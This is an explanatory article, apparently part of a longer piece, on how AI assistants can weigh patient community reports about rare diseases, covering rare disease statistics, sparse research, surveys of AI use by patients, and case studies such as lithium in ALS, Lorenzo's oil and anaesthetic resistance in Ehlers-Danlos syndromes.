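# How AI assistants should weigh patient community knowledge for rare diseases

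## Why do people with rare diseases turn to each other, and now to AI?

A rare disease is one that affects fewer people than a threshold set by law. Most rare diseases have no approved treatment and only a small medical literature, so patients and their families have long gathered knowledge among themselves, through online groups, associations and their own studies. Many now also ask AI assistants, whose answers draw mostly on written text. Where the medical text is sparse, patients' reports may be the best information available, or they may be wrong, so an assistant has to decide how much weight to give them.

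### How rare is rare?

European Union law sets the threshold for a rare disease at 5 people in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. The United States sets it at fewer than 200,000 people in the country, which was about 86 per 100,000 when Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983, according to *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019). "Ultra-rare" has no single legal meaning. A common cut-off is 1 in 50,000, which is used by NICE, the body that assesses treatments in England, according to *Global insight into rare disease and orphan drug definitions*.

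Nobody has a settled count of rare diseases. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found 6,172 in Orphanet, the main European database, after leaving out subtypes. Other estimates are as high as 10,000 or 11,000. Together the diseases affect between 3.5% and 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people.

Those people are spread very unevenly across diseases. Of the 3,585 diseases for which Nguengang Wakap and colleagues had usable figures, the 149 most common account for about 80% of all patients, while 84.5% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* puts 98% of that country's patients in 11% of the diseases, but it also uses Orphanet's prevalence figures, so a similar result was to be expected. A person with a rare disease most likely has one of a few hundred comparatively common ones, such as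 cystic fibrosis, with specialist clinics and thousands of papers. But for most of the listed diseases, 2,496 of the 3,585, the only information on frequency came from reports of single cases, which average about 34 patients per disease worldwide.

Few rare diseases have an approved drug. Fermaglich and Miller (2023), in *A comprehensive study of the rare diseases and conditions*, counted 392 with at least one approval under the US Orphan Drug Act by the end of 2022. That is 4% to 6% of all rare diseases, depending on the estimate of how many exist. Cancers accounted for 38% of the approvals. Some of the drugs neither cure the disease nor change its course. For Europe, Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap*, found an approved drug for 129 of 5,257 rare diseases, or 2.5%. They excluded cancers and 542 diseases whose papers, trials and approvals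 had come in an unusual order. Both exclusions probably lower the share.

### Why the literature is thin

Ardigò and colleagues counted papers as well as drugs. Half of the diseases had publications but no registered clinical trial and no sign of a drug in development. These diseases had a median of 54 papers, and a quarter of them had seven or fewer. Diseases with an approved drug had a median of 4,308, about 80 times as many. The counts come from an automated search with a possible error of 10% to 15%, which is small compared with that difference.

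The first reason is that conventional trials are hard to run when so few people have the disease. Suppose a treatment raises the share of patients who improve from 30% to 50%, which would be a large effect. A conventional trial would need roughly 90 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A disease that affects one person in a million has about 450 patients in the European Union, so the trial would have to enrol four in ten of them. These patients live in different countries. Whicher, Philbin and Aronson point out in *An overview of the impact of rare disease characteristics on research methodology* (2018) that they also differ in severity, in how fast the disease progresses and in what treatments they have already had. These differences add noise to a small sample.

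Some trial designs need fewer people. In a crossover trial, each patient takes both the treatment and the comparison, in random order, and serves as their own control. This works only if the disease stays stable across both periods and the treatment's effect wears off between them. Many rare diseases get steadily worse, so a crossover trial won't work for them.

A clinician who meets one patient with an ultra-rare disease may never meet a second. In a survey in Kazakhstan, *The Awareness of Rare Diseases Among Medical Students and Practicing Physicians*, 38 of 101 physicians said they had never met anyone with any rare disease, though 40 of the 101 were still in training. *Awareness and Knowledge of Rare Diseases in German Dentists* cites a 2019 survey of 113 Belgian general practitioners, in which 44% called their own knowledge of rare diseases "reduced" and 42% called it "poor". Both samples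 are small and the Belgian figures are self-ratings, but a review of many such surveys, *Knowledge and awareness of rare diseases among healthcare professionals* (2026), found the same pattern among nurses, dentists and specialists in several countries. A doctor with only one patient can publish a case report, but it cannot separate the effects of the disease from what is peculiar to that person, or show what would have happened without the treatment.

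Even when a rare disease trial starts, its results often go unpublished. *Noncompletion and nonpublication of trials studying rare diseases* (Rees, Pica and colleagues, 2019) followed 659 randomised trials registered between 2010 and 2012. Sponsors stopped 199 of them early, nearly a third of those because too few patients enrolled. About a fifth of the stopped trials ended for a good reason, such as a safety problem or an early answer. Of the trials that finished, 31.5% were still unpublished four years later. Over half of the 659 trials stopped early or stayed unpublished, and those trials had enrolled 18,148 patients. The data are more than a decade old. The study also had no comparison group of common disease trials, so it can't show whether rarity was the reason.

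Research funding tends to go to better-known conditions. Balfour, Cowley and colleagues report in *The patient-driven Rare Disease Research Network* (2025) that funders and companies put over £1 billion into UK rare disease research between 2016 and 2021, but more than 80% of the conditions received none of it. Ardigò and colleagues found that, among the 129 diseases with a European drug, publication rates rose after the first clinical trial. A disease that never gets a trial may therefore never get the papers that would attract one, though they caution that their data cannot show whether trials lead to papers or papers lead to trials.

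The research that does get published may also not address the questions patients have. Balfour and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Treweek and colleagues, which included rare diseases and examined the primary outcomes of published trials. A primary outcome is the one result a trial is designed to measure. Patients and health professionals with experience of the conditions agreed with the researchers' choice only 28% of the time.

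### What patients collect among themselves

Soriano-Martin, Ruiz-González and colleagues interviewed 17 patients in Spain for *Lived Experiences of Patients With Rare Diseases and Healthcare System Barriers* (2026). One woman with a mitochondrial disease had waited 14 years for her diagnosis. Afterwards she kept getting different information, searched on her own, and could not tell whether what she found was true. People in her position look for others who have been through the same thing. In a national US survey from early 2025, Susannah Fox found that half of adults in rare disease households had gone online in the past year to find people with similar health concerns, compared with 37% of other adults. Eight in ten of those who looked found such people.

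Patient communities offer knowledge in four main forms, and it matters which one an AI assistant is dealing with because people can count different things in each.

Forum posts are the most plentiful kind of patient community knowledge. For *Facebook Support Groups for Rare Pediatric Diseases*, Titgemeyer and Schaaf (2020) searched Facebook in March 2019 for groups on 4,246 rare diseases that begin before adulthood. They found 6,398 groups, covering about one disease in five. Most were small and inactive: the median group had 33 members, and 4,021 groups had seen no activity in the previous month. For 326 diseases, the only group had a single member, presumably the founder. Only 10% of diseases affecting fewer than one person in a million had a group, compared with 70% of those affecting 1 to 9 people in 100,000. Titgemeyer and Schaaf searched in English and will have missed some groups,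 but patient communities were scarcest for the diseases that also have the fewest papers. In addition, 69% of the groups were private, so only approved members could read their posts. Readers can learn from a post what happened to one person, but not how many others took the same drug and had nothing to write about.

Over years of answering members' questions, a patient association builds up leaflets, helpline answers, names of doctors who have seen the disease before, and warnings about particular drugs or anaesthetics. Someone has selected and edited this material, often with a clinician's help, which should remove some errors. But associations seldom keep a record of the editing, so someone who reads in a leaflet that "many members react badly to this drug" usually can't tell whether the claim is based on four phone calls or four hundred.

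A registry is an organised collection of data on people with one disease. Everyone answers the same questions, often year after year, so a registry can show that 40 of 200 enrolled people had a given symptom. Forty forum posts about a symptom don't show how many people were without it. Clinicians run many registries, and patients help govern others. The US research funder PCORI has supported nine networks for rare diseases in which patients and caregivers share control with clinicians and researchers, according to Whicher and colleagues. The people who enrol may still differ from those who never hear of the registry or are too ill to fill in the forms.

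In a patient-run study, patients choose the question and help design the test. Balfour and colleagues suggest that a question might start with a person with two conditions noticing that a drug for one makes the other better or worse. No trial of the drug would have been designed to look for that effect. Their Rare Disease Research Network, which began as an idea from an ultra-rare disease patient group, matches patient groups with researchers. It opened in November 2024 and had nearly 250 members within six months, but it is too new to have a record of finished studies.

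### How an AI assistant comes by its answers

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text by predicting the next word, or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings so that the word that actually came next becomes a little more probable. A fact that appears thousands of times in the text affects those settings strongly, while a fact from two case reports may barely affect them. Developers then train the model further to answer questions usefully. With retrieval, the system also searches for documents related to the user's question and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model can then draw on text that is newer than its training or was too scarce to affect it much. Retrieval can find only what people have written down and left open to outsiders, which excludes most of those Facebook groups.

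A model can write fluently about a disease whether its training data covered it well or barely. When it presents a false or invented statement as fact, researchers call that a hallucination. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence in each, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. For a disease with seven papers, abstention will be the correct response to many questions, but it will frustrate a parent who has already heard the same from several doctors.

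### Who asks, and what for

The best national figure on AI use comes from the same 2025 survey by Fox. In rare disease households, 38% of adults had used a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini in the past year to learn about a health condition or treatment, compared with 21% of other adults. The polling firm SSRS drew a random sample of 2,012 people, but only 180 lived in such households, so the margin of error for them is 8.9 points either way, which still leaves a real gap. However, the question appears under "your own healthcare" in SSRS's *Rare Disease and Caregiving Survey* and covers any condition, so a father who asks ChatGPT about his bad back counts if his daughter has a rare disease.

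The figure is also old by now. *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (Merck Manuals, April 2026) reported much higher use among Americans in general than Fox had found in rare disease households a year earlier. However, the question was worded differently, and Merck Manuals offers its own AI search tool. It is unclear whether people with rare diseases still use AI more than everyone else, but they do seem wary of it. *Rare disease patients are adopting AI faster than they are trusting it* (Bionews, 2026) surveyed 617 people in five of Bionews's rare disease communities and found that every kind of AI use rose within a single quarter, while 34.7% trusted AI "much less" than human sources. Bionews publishes rare disease news, so it has a stake in that comparison.

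*Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Participatory Medicine*) takes the closest look at what people do with these tools. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed 115 people, of whom 74 were parents or guardians of a child with a rare disease and 41 were patients. Two US umbrella organisations, COMBINEDBrain and the EveryLife Foundation, passed the survey link to their member groups, which sent it out by email and closed newsletter. The researchers asked the groups to keep the link off open social media to prevent bots and duplicate answers. The convenience sample was highly educated, with 76% holding a university degree, and everyone in it had some tie to a patient network. Respondents had consulted an average of 7.3 health professionals before getting the right diagnosis.

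Of the 115 people surveyed, 63 (54.8%) had used generative AI for something to do with the rare disease. The difference between this figure and Fox's 38% doesn't show growth, because Fox asked a random sample about any health topic in the past year, while this survey asked members of patient networks whether they had ever used AI for the rare disease. Blease and colleagues give most results as shares of all 115 people, including the 52 who had never used AI, so several results look smaller than they are for users.

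| What people used AI for | Number | Share of all 115 | Share of the 63 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring treatments or clinical trials | 53 | 46% | 84% |
| Interpreting tests or clinical notes | 37 | 32% | 59% |
| Finding specialists or care centres | 29 | 25% | 46% |
| Suggesting possible diagnoses | 28 | 24% | 44% |
| Emotional or social support | 18 | 16% | 29% |
| Preparing questions for a visit | 17 | 15% | 27% |

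The most common use of AI is also the one where published evidence tends to be thinnest. Thirty-seven respondents (32.2%) said AI had influenced their medical decisions, ten of them strongly. If all 37 were AI users, they made up nearly six in ten users. Eleven respondents said AI had contributed to a formal diagnosis. One patient entered years of lab results and doctors' notes into ChatGPT, which named the disease that a specialist later confirmed. Most respondents were diagnosed before these tools existed, so the survey provides little evidence of how often AI contributes to a diagnosis.

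Seven people (6.1%) reported harm or a bad outcome. This low number is only partly reassuring, because people can report only the harm they noticed, and the errors respondents described were easy to miss. One parent caught a tool giving the wrong number of exons (a gene's coding segments) for the gene MED13L. The same parent had a genetic report that listed a frameshift, in which added or missing DNA letters change how everything after them is read, but a tool called it a nonsense variant, in which one changed letter creates a premature stop signal. Somebody without that parent's training would probably have believed the wrong label. Another parent got references to papers that don't exist, made by combining real authors, titles and journals. The quoted comments don't include dates or model versions, so they don't show how current models would perform.

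About 62% of respondents were at least moderately concerned about accuracy, and several said they check answers by asking for sources and reading them, or by putting the same question to a second AI tool. Blease and colleagues take this as a sign of careful, critical use, contrary to the common worry among clinicians that patients believe whatever a chatbot tells them. That seems fair for these respondents, but it can't safely be extended to people with less schooling and no patient group to support them. They also see a weakness in how much of the checking stays online. Two models trained on the same few papers can easily make the same mistake.

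A clinician would be the obvious person to check AI output, but 90 of the 115 people (78.3%) had not discussed any with one. However, 52 of the 115 had no output to discuss. If all 52 are among the 90, then 38 of the 63 AI users (about 60%) had not discussed their output with a clinician. Of the 23 people who did, 14 found the clinician supportive and nine met with scepticism.

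## How often have patient communities been right?

Nobody has worked out how often patient communities are right about rare diseases, so an assistant has no known success rate to start from when weighing what their members report. Researchers have tested a few well-known claims that patients or parents made or acted on, with very different results. Others have counted the errors in online groups post by post.

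### Local anaesthetic in Ehlers-Danlos syndromes

The Ehlers-Danlos syndromes (EDS) are inherited disorders of connective tissue, which supports the skin, joints and blood vessels. People with EDS often report that dental injections fail to numb them. The clinician Alan Hakim heard this from some of his patients in London and decided that "it was a question we should ask every patient", according to Chronic Pain Partners' *Many Ehlers-Danlos Patients Cannot go Numb at the Dentists*.

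The medical literature of the time contained very little support for these patients. *Resistance to local anesthesia in people with the Ehlers-Danlos Syndromes* (Schubart, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) describes two small experiments. In 1990, Arendt-Nielsen and colleagues injected lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic, into the skin of eight people with the hypermobile type of EDS and eight people without EDS, then tested for pain with a laser. After five minutes both groups were numb, but after an hour only the people without EDS were still numb. In the other experiment, researchers applied an anaesthetic cream for up to two hours. It fully numbed 15 controls and ten people with very flexible joints but no EDS, but it did not fully numb the seven people with EDS. On this basis, the 2012 review *Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome, Hypermobility Type* advised clinicians to expect some resistance and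 suggested that a double dose might work. The experiments had tested 15 people with EDS in total, and many clinicians remained unsure how to interpret the complaint.

Schubart and colleagues then surveyed a much larger group. The Ehlers-Danlos Society distributed the survey through social media and its newsletter three times in 2018, inviting people with EDS and their friends without it to answer. Of the 980 people with EDS who had received a local anaesthetic, 860 (88%) recalled at least one that had not worked properly, compared with 83 (33%) of 249 people without EDS.

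That gap probably overstates the difference. People whose injections had always worked had less reason to fill in the survey. Respondents reported their own diagnoses, and nobody checked their dental records. They also reported whether an anaesthetic had *ever* failed, which is more likely the more injections a person has had. If one injection in ten failed for everybody, someone with four injections would have a 34% chance of at least one failure, and someone with twenty would have an 88% chance. People with EDS may well have more procedures than their friends, but five times as many seems too high, so this probably doesn't explain the whole result.

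The answers about particular drugs are even weaker evidence. Only 8% of those who had received lidocaine called its pain relief adequate, compared with 30% for articaine, another local anaesthetic. But the articaine figure comes from 12 people out of 40, and the survey asked about individual drugs only when people had already reported a problem. Also, 623 respondents said they had received procaine, which dentists have largely stopped using. Many of these respondents probably used its old brand name, Novocain, to mean whatever anaesthetic they were given.

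Later controlled work is scarce. Dasika, Deutch and Hoefnagel (2026), in *2‐Chloroprocaine vs. Lidocaine in a Patient With Hypermobile Ehlers–Danlos Syndrome*, cite a 2019 comparison with healthy controls that also found more anaesthetic failure in EDS, but conclude that the evidence still rests mainly on surveys and patients' accounts. They tested one pregnant woman, injecting lidocaine into one forearm and 2-chloroprocaine into the other without telling her which was which. After a minute, lidocaine had dulled a pinprick slightly and 2-chloroprocaine a great deal. This fits her history, but one test after one minute may only show that 2-chloroprocaine acts faster. Dasika and colleagues attribute the difference to a liver enzyme that breaks down lidocaine quickly in this patient. That seems doubtful, since the enzyme acts on the drug only after it has left the skin.

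The case report also misquotes the survey, stating that only 8% of respondents who had received lidocaine felt any effect, when the question was about adequate relief. An assistant that retrieved only the case report would repeat a stronger claim than any patient had made.

Patients with EDS were probably right that local anaesthetic fails more often for them than for other people. The two experiments agree with the survey, and they did not rely on anyone's memory. We don't know how much more often it fails or what the remedy is. A double dose would make sense if the drug drained away faster through loose tissue, but Schubart and colleagues cite a study in which an injected solution spread at the same rate in people with and without EDS.

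### Lithium in ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, and most patients die within a few years. In February 2008 Fornai and colleagues reported, in *Lithium delays progression of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, that lithium seemed to slow the disease dramatically. They gave 16 patients lithium with riluzole, the standard drug, and 28 patients riluzole alone. Over 15 months none of the 16 died, while more than a quarter of the others did. The trial was tiny and had no placebo. Doctors already prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder, so patients with ALS could get it at once.

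Many patients with ALS started taking lithium without waiting for a second trial. Paul Wicks, a researcher at the company PatientsLikeMe, told Zimmerman (2011), in *Patient-Driven Social Network Refutes Study, Publishes Its Own Results*, that they "were self-choosing, they were getting it from their own neurologist". PatientsLikeMe ran a website where people with ALS recorded their treatments and regularly scored abilities such as walking, speaking and swallowing, so it had data on people taking lithium and on similar people who were not.

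Simply comparing lithium users with other patients could have been misleading, because people who try an unproven drug may be declining faster than others, or may be fitter and better informed. *Accelerated clinical discovery using self-reported patient data collected online* (Wicks et al., 2011) therefore compared 149 lithium users with 447 controls whose disease had followed a similar course before the users started the drug. If lithium worked, the users' scores should have fallen more slowly than the controls', but the study found no difference after 12 months.

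PatientsLikeMe released early results before any of the formal follow-up trials had enrolled patients, according to Healthcare IT Today's *PatientsLikeMe Social Network Refutes Published Clinical Trial* (2011). "Refutes" was too strong for a study without randomisation or blinding, and the company had a commercial interest in showing that its data could be used to test treatments. But the randomised trials supported its finding. In *Lithium in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (LiCALS)* (2013), a double-blind trial, 54 of 107 patients on lithium were alive after 18 months, compared with 63 of 107 on placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

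The mistaken idea in this case came from a journal, so it is not a simple example of patients being wrong. Patients acted on a published trial, and other patients' records helped to correct the mistake. Individual patients could hardly have found the answer on their own, because ALS progresses at very different speeds in different people. A man whose walking held up for six months on lithium could not tell whether the drug was the reason.

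Researchers later pooled three randomised trials of lithium in ALS and divided the patients by genotype. Among people with two copies of a variant of the gene UNC13A, about 70% of those on lithium survived for a year, compared with about 40% of those on placebo. Roughly one in six people with ALS has this genotype, so the overall averages could have hidden a real benefit. At that rate, about 25 of the 149 people in the PatientsLikeMe analysis would have had it. But this subgroup was small, and researchers who divide a failed trial into enough subgroups will often find one that seems to benefit by chance.

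Researchers designed a new randomised trial, MAGNET, to test the idea in people with two copies of the variant. They planned to enrol 171 patients in Europe and Australia and give them lithium or placebo for up to two years. The trial ended on 1 November 2025, according to CTIS's *Magnet Study*, a copy of its entry in the EU trials register, which includes no results. The planned end in the ISRCTN register was June 2026. The researchers could stop early for a clear benefit or a clear lack of one, so the end date doesn't show whether lithium helped. Until the results are out, an assistant can tell a patient that lithium does not help people with ALS on average, but that it's not yet known whether it helps those with two copies of the variant.

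### Spontaneous coronary artery dissection

In spontaneous coronary artery dissection (SCAD), the wall of a heart artery tears and blocks blood flow, causing a heart attack, often in a fairly young woman with none of the usual risk factors. In 2009 doctors regarded SCAD as extremely rare, and the literature consisted mostly of case reports and small series. Meanwhile, women who had survived it were finding one another in an online community run by the US charity WomenHeart. Several of them asked the Mayo Clinic to study it.

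The patients claimed that there were enough of them to study. Tweet, Gulati and colleagues tested this in *Spontaneous Coronary Artery Dissection* (2011), a pilot study that recruited through the online community. They filled all 12 places within a week of getting ethical approval. All 12 participants sent in their medical records and the X-ray films of their heart arteries, which the researchers used to check each diagnosis independently.

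The pilot showed that researchers could quickly find patients with a confirmed diagnosis through an online group. It could not show what causes SCAD or how to treat it, and it could not measure how often people die of it, because everyone in the group had survived. The Mayo Clinic then built a much larger registry, and later work linked SCAD to fibromuscular dysplasia, a disorder that weakens arteries elsewhere in the body. Cardiologists now consider SCAD an important cause of heart attacks in women under 50. Doctors had previously missed many cases, so the patients were right that their condition deserved more attention.

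### Lorenzo's oil

X-linked adrenoleukodystrophy (ALD) is an inherited disease in which fats called very long-chain fatty acids build up in the body. In roughly a third of boys who inherit it, the insulation around the brain's nerve fibres breaks down during childhood, usually leading to severe disability and death within a few years. When doctors diagnosed Lorenzo Odone in 1984, they had no treatment to offer. Diets that excluded the fatty acids had left patients' blood levels high because the body makes these fats itself.

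Lorenzo's parents, Augusto and Michaela Odone, had no medical training. They read the research, organised a scientific meeting, and chose a mixture of two oils that makes the body produce less harmful fats in place of very long-chain fatty acids. They predicted that the mixture would bring the level of these acids in the blood down to normal, and it did within weeks. The 1992 film *Lorenzo's Oil* made the treatment famous.

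*A Two-Year Trial of Oleic and Erucic Acids* (Aubourg and colleagues, 1993) examined whether lower levels in the blood would protect the brain and nerves. Most of the patients were adults with adrenomyeloneuropathy, a slower form of the disease that affects the spinal cord. Their blood levels fell, but their health did not meaningfully improve, and several developed low counts of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The trial had no placebo group, though a strong benefit should still have been visible. The oil has also not stopped the disease in boys who already have symptoms.

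The oil's preventive use is harder to judge. *Follow-up of 89 Asymptomatic Patients With Adrenoleukodystrophy Treated With Lorenzo's Oil* (Moser et al., 2005) tracked boys who had the mutation but no symptoms. Over an average of about seven years, 24% developed abnormal brain scans and 11% developed neurological symptoms as well. Boys whose fatty acid levels fell further were less likely to develop abnormal scans. The oil may work when boys take it consistently. But families who managed a demanding diet for years may also have differed from other families, or boys with milder disease may have found it easier to keep their levels down. The study had no placebo group, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

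The Odones were right about the chemistry but wrong about what it would achieve for patients who were already ill. Professional researchers make the same mistake fairly often, since many drugs improve a laboratory measurement without helping patients. Lorenzo lived to 30, far longer than his doctors had expected. His survival was the strongest evidence many families had, but he also received exceptional nursing care for more than twenty years, and his case alone cannot show whether the oil or the nursing prolonged his life.

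### How accurate are the posts?

Researchers studied these four claims because somebody thought they were worth testing. Most of what patients tell each other is never tested, so another approach is to check ordinary posts.

*Social Media Content of Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis Groups and Pages on Facebook* (Kochan, Ong and colleagues, 2021) is the only one of these studies about a rare disease. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs for no known reason and usually gets steadily worse. The researchers searched Facebook in January 2019, kept the 12 groups and 27 pages that were public, in English and focused on the disease, and read every tenth post. Three other studies covered common conditions. *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group* (Høj, Thomsen and colleagues, 2025) rated comments about asthma, hay fever and eczema. *What I've Learned from E-Patients*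 (Hoch and Ferguson, 2005) reported on a US epilepsy forum. The last study covered the Breast Cancer Mailing List, a large email group, from January to April 2005.

| Community | Rare disease? | What counted as a fault | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary fibrosis on Facebook (Kochan and colleagues) | Yes | Recommending a treatment that the guidelines do not recommend | 5% of 523 posts |
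| Danish Facebook group on asthma and allergies (Høj and colleagues) | No | At least one wrong or unproven detail | 12% of 7,515 comments |
| US epilepsy forum (Hoch and Ferguson) | No | At least partly mistaken, misinterpreted, outdated or incomplete | About 6% of posts |
| Breast Cancer Mailing List | No | False or misleading | 0.22% of 4,600 messages |

The highest rate, among Danes with asthma, is more than fifty times the lowest, among breast cancer patients, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. On the breast cancer list, a single researcher first picked out 32 suspicious statements, and reviewers who knew the study's hypothesis then judged those, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast cancer online forum proves its worth*. Any error that the first researcher overlooked counted as accurate. Høj and colleagues had two people rate every comment, and they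 classified a comment as misleading if it contained even one unproven detail.

Much of a group's advice can also be faulty even when few of its posts are, because most posts contain no medical claim. In the Danish group, 77% of comments were neither useful nor misleading; they offered sympathy, for instance, or told a personal story. Høj and colleagues report that 11% were useful and 12% misleading, while the counts in their table of topics add up to 890 useful comments and 832 misleading ones. By either count, someone who followed the advice in this group would have been misled about half the time.

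Comments that urged people to change what they did were no better. Høj and colleagues counted 1,698 of these and rated 52% inaccurate. The exact figure is doubtful, because 52% would be about 880 comments, slightly more than all the misleading ones in the table. Useful comments clearly outnumbered misleading ones on lung function (21 to 4) and prevention (30 to 11). Misleading comments slightly outnumbered useful ones on exercise and alternative therapy, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

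The 5% for pulmonary fibrosis has the same problem. It amounts to about 26 of the 523 posts, and only 80 posts were mainly about giving or asking for advice. If all the harmful posts were among those 80, about a third of the advice posts were harmful. Kochan and colleagues don't report the overlap, so the true share may be much lower. They found at least one harmful post in 35% of the groups and pages. Since they read only every tenth post, the true share of groups and pages with a harmful post must be at least that high.

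Kochan and colleagues found that harmful posts had fewer likes, and that posts with more than five likes or more than five comments were less likely to be harmful. These results suggest the opposite of what they write in their abstract, that posts with misinformation get more engagement. Posts with more guideline content were more likely to contain a harmful recommendation, so a reader could not assume that a post was safe because most of it was correct.

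### Accurate according to whom?

In the pulmonary fibrosis study, a post counted as "harmful" if it recommended something outside the guidelines. Nobody checked whether any reader had come to harm. Guidelines are a reasonable standard for many posts, such as those promoting unproven stem cell treatments, but they change. Half of the posts were more than 630 days old, and the oldest was almost 12 years old. Kochan and colleagues suggest that some of the harmful posts described treatments that research had since discredited, such as inhaled N-acetylcysteine. A patient who wrote about such a treatment may have been repeating what a doctor had prescribed.

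Raters can also mark correct advice as misleading, and this error matters more for rare diseases. Høj and colleagues put "wrong" and "unproven" in the same category. This does little harm for asthma, because researchers have tested most of the common advice. For a disease with seven papers, nearly everything patients know is unproven, and a rater using the same rule would mark it all as misleading. Before 1990, a post advising people with EDS to tell the dentist that lidocaine wears off early would have counted as misleading. In the spring of 2008, a post linking to the lithium trial would have met Kochan and colleagues' standard for useful scientific information, because it quoted a published study. It would also have counted as harmful if it recommended taking the drug.

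These studies all measure how often patients agree with established medical opinion, so they cannot show how often patients are right where the guidelines have nothing to offer. The rate of agreement is still useful, because a group that gets settled questions wrong deserves less trust when the answer is unknown.

### Do members correct each other?

On the breast cancer list, other members spotted seven of the ten false or misleading messages and posted corrections within about four and a half hours on average. Hoch and Ferguson also saw members of the epilepsy forum correct each other frequently, and thought that members overestimated how much of the material was wrong. They give no figure for how many errors went uncorrected. Hoch, a neurologist, had expected mostly emotional support, but about 70% of the posts were about the disease, its treatment and the practicalities of living with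 it. He learned things from them that he later told his own patients. His judgement deserves some weight because he started out sceptical, though a colleague of his had founded the forum.

A false statement in an online group gets corrected only if someone who knows better reads it. Dhatariya (2006), in *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, raised this objection to the breast cancer study by Esquivel and colleagues. He wrote that breast cancer is common and gets a great deal of attention online, whereas in his experience vast ignorance remains about rarer conditions. He offered only an anecdote, but it is supported by the fact that most Facebook groups for rare childhood diseases are small and inactive. A wrong statement there might stand for years. Members of a small group may also share a source of error, such as one confident founder or one doctor they have all seen.

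### Websites of patient organisations

Patient associations publish more carefully than individuals do. *Rare Diseases on the Internet* (Pauer, Litzkendorf and colleagues, 2017) covers 693 websites, nearly all in German, that research assistants found by searching Google for the names of all 8,000 or so rare diseases on Orphanet's list. The 269 sites run by support groups and patient organisations scored about the same as the 186 run by medical institutions (P = 0.19), while the 52 run by individual patients or relatives scored significantly lower.

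Pauer and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that support groups' information is "as reliable as" that of medical institutions. They compared sites on ten formal criteria, such as whether a site named its authors, gave the date of its last update, had a privacy statement, and offered a way to get in touch. Nobody checked the medical content, and Pauer and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria cannot verify it. A page could therefore meet all ten criteria and still recommend the wrong dose. The study also found no significant difference between the two groups, which is weaker evidence than showing that they are equal.

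Checks of this kind may not be a good proxy for accuracy. Elmer Bernstam and colleagues found 41 false statements on breast cancer websites, on 5.2% of the sites they examined. Bernstam told Medical Xpress (2008) that people learn to look for named authors with stated credentials and affiliations, "but none of this ensures accuracy".

The German study does show that most of the sites document their claims badly. Only a third of all 693 websites met the criterion on sources, and about half made clear what evidence their medical statements were based on. An assistant that retrieves a page from a patient organisation or a hospital will often be unable to trace a claim to its source.

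### Which kinds of claim held up

Patients were most often right about things they could observe directly and repeatedly. A person in a dentist's chair knows within minutes whether the tooth still hurts, and can compare one visit with the next or with what friends describe. When hundreds of people with the same disease report the same failure, the rate their reports suggest may be very inaccurate, but the problem is probably real. The women with SCAD could also see for themselves that there were more of them than the literature suggested.

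Claims that a treatment slows or prevents a disease were right much less often. Patients taking lithium can't feel how much they would have declined without it, and nobody can see whether Lorenzo's oil spared a boy brain damage. Finding out requires a comparison group. Patients could supply one for lithium only because they had all been recording the same scores on a shared website for months.

Patients' observations also held up better than their explanations and remedies. Local anaesthetic probably fails more often in people with EDS, but neither patients nor doctors have established why, or what to use instead. The Odones' oil had the effect on blood that they predicted, but it helped patients who were already ill less than they had hoped. An assistant can accept that something happened to a patient and still doubt the patient's explanation.

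Four cases can suggest this pattern but can't establish it or provide a success rate. We know about them because something memorable followed, such as a film, a national registry, or headlines about patients overturning a trial. In the Danish group alone, members posted 1,698 comments urging a change in behaviour over the 24 weeks that Høj and colleagues sampled. Nobody will ever test most of those suggestions, and the wrong ones will mostly be forgotten. Researchers also tend to test claims that already seem plausible, which raises the share of tested claims that succeed. To make a fair estimate, people who didn't know how later research turned out would need to list claims from old forum archives, and every claim that trials or registries have since settled would then need to be checked. None of the studies above attempted this, and the result would still cover only diseases with enough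 research to settle the claims, which most rare diseases lack.

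## How much should a patient report count when published evidence is thin?

Because nobody knows how often patient communities are right, an assistant has to judge each claim by the evidence behind it. One patient's report is usually weak evidence that a drug caused something. Several reports can be strong evidence if they are independent of each other. Even a weak suspicion can justify a precaution that is easy and low-risk.

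Suppose people with a rare muscle disease have only one drug that makes them stronger. Ten members of their online group have reported fainting in their first week on it. The published literature on the drug is a few case reports, none of which mentions fainting. A member whose doctor has just prescribed the drug asks an AI assistant whether it causes fainting.

### How guideline writers rate weak evidence

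More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, rate medical evidence with a system called GRADE (Pai, Yeung and colleagues, 2019, *Strategies for eliciting and synthesizing evidence for guidelines in rare diseases*). It has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current rules for evidence about treatments. Randomised trials start at high, and reviewers lower the rating if, for example, the trials lost track of many patients. Studies without randomisation start at low, because people who get a treatment tend to differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment never fully removes the difference. A case series describes only treated people, so it has no comparison group and almost always drops to very low.

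The ten posts about fainting are at best a case series without medical records, so they would rate as very low under GRADE. The published case reports on the same drug would get the same rating, as would most of what doctors know about treating most rare diseases. GRADE therefore gives an assistant little help in choosing between a patient's report and a doctor's. A very low rating means that the evidence is too weak to settle whether a claim is true, not that the claim is false.

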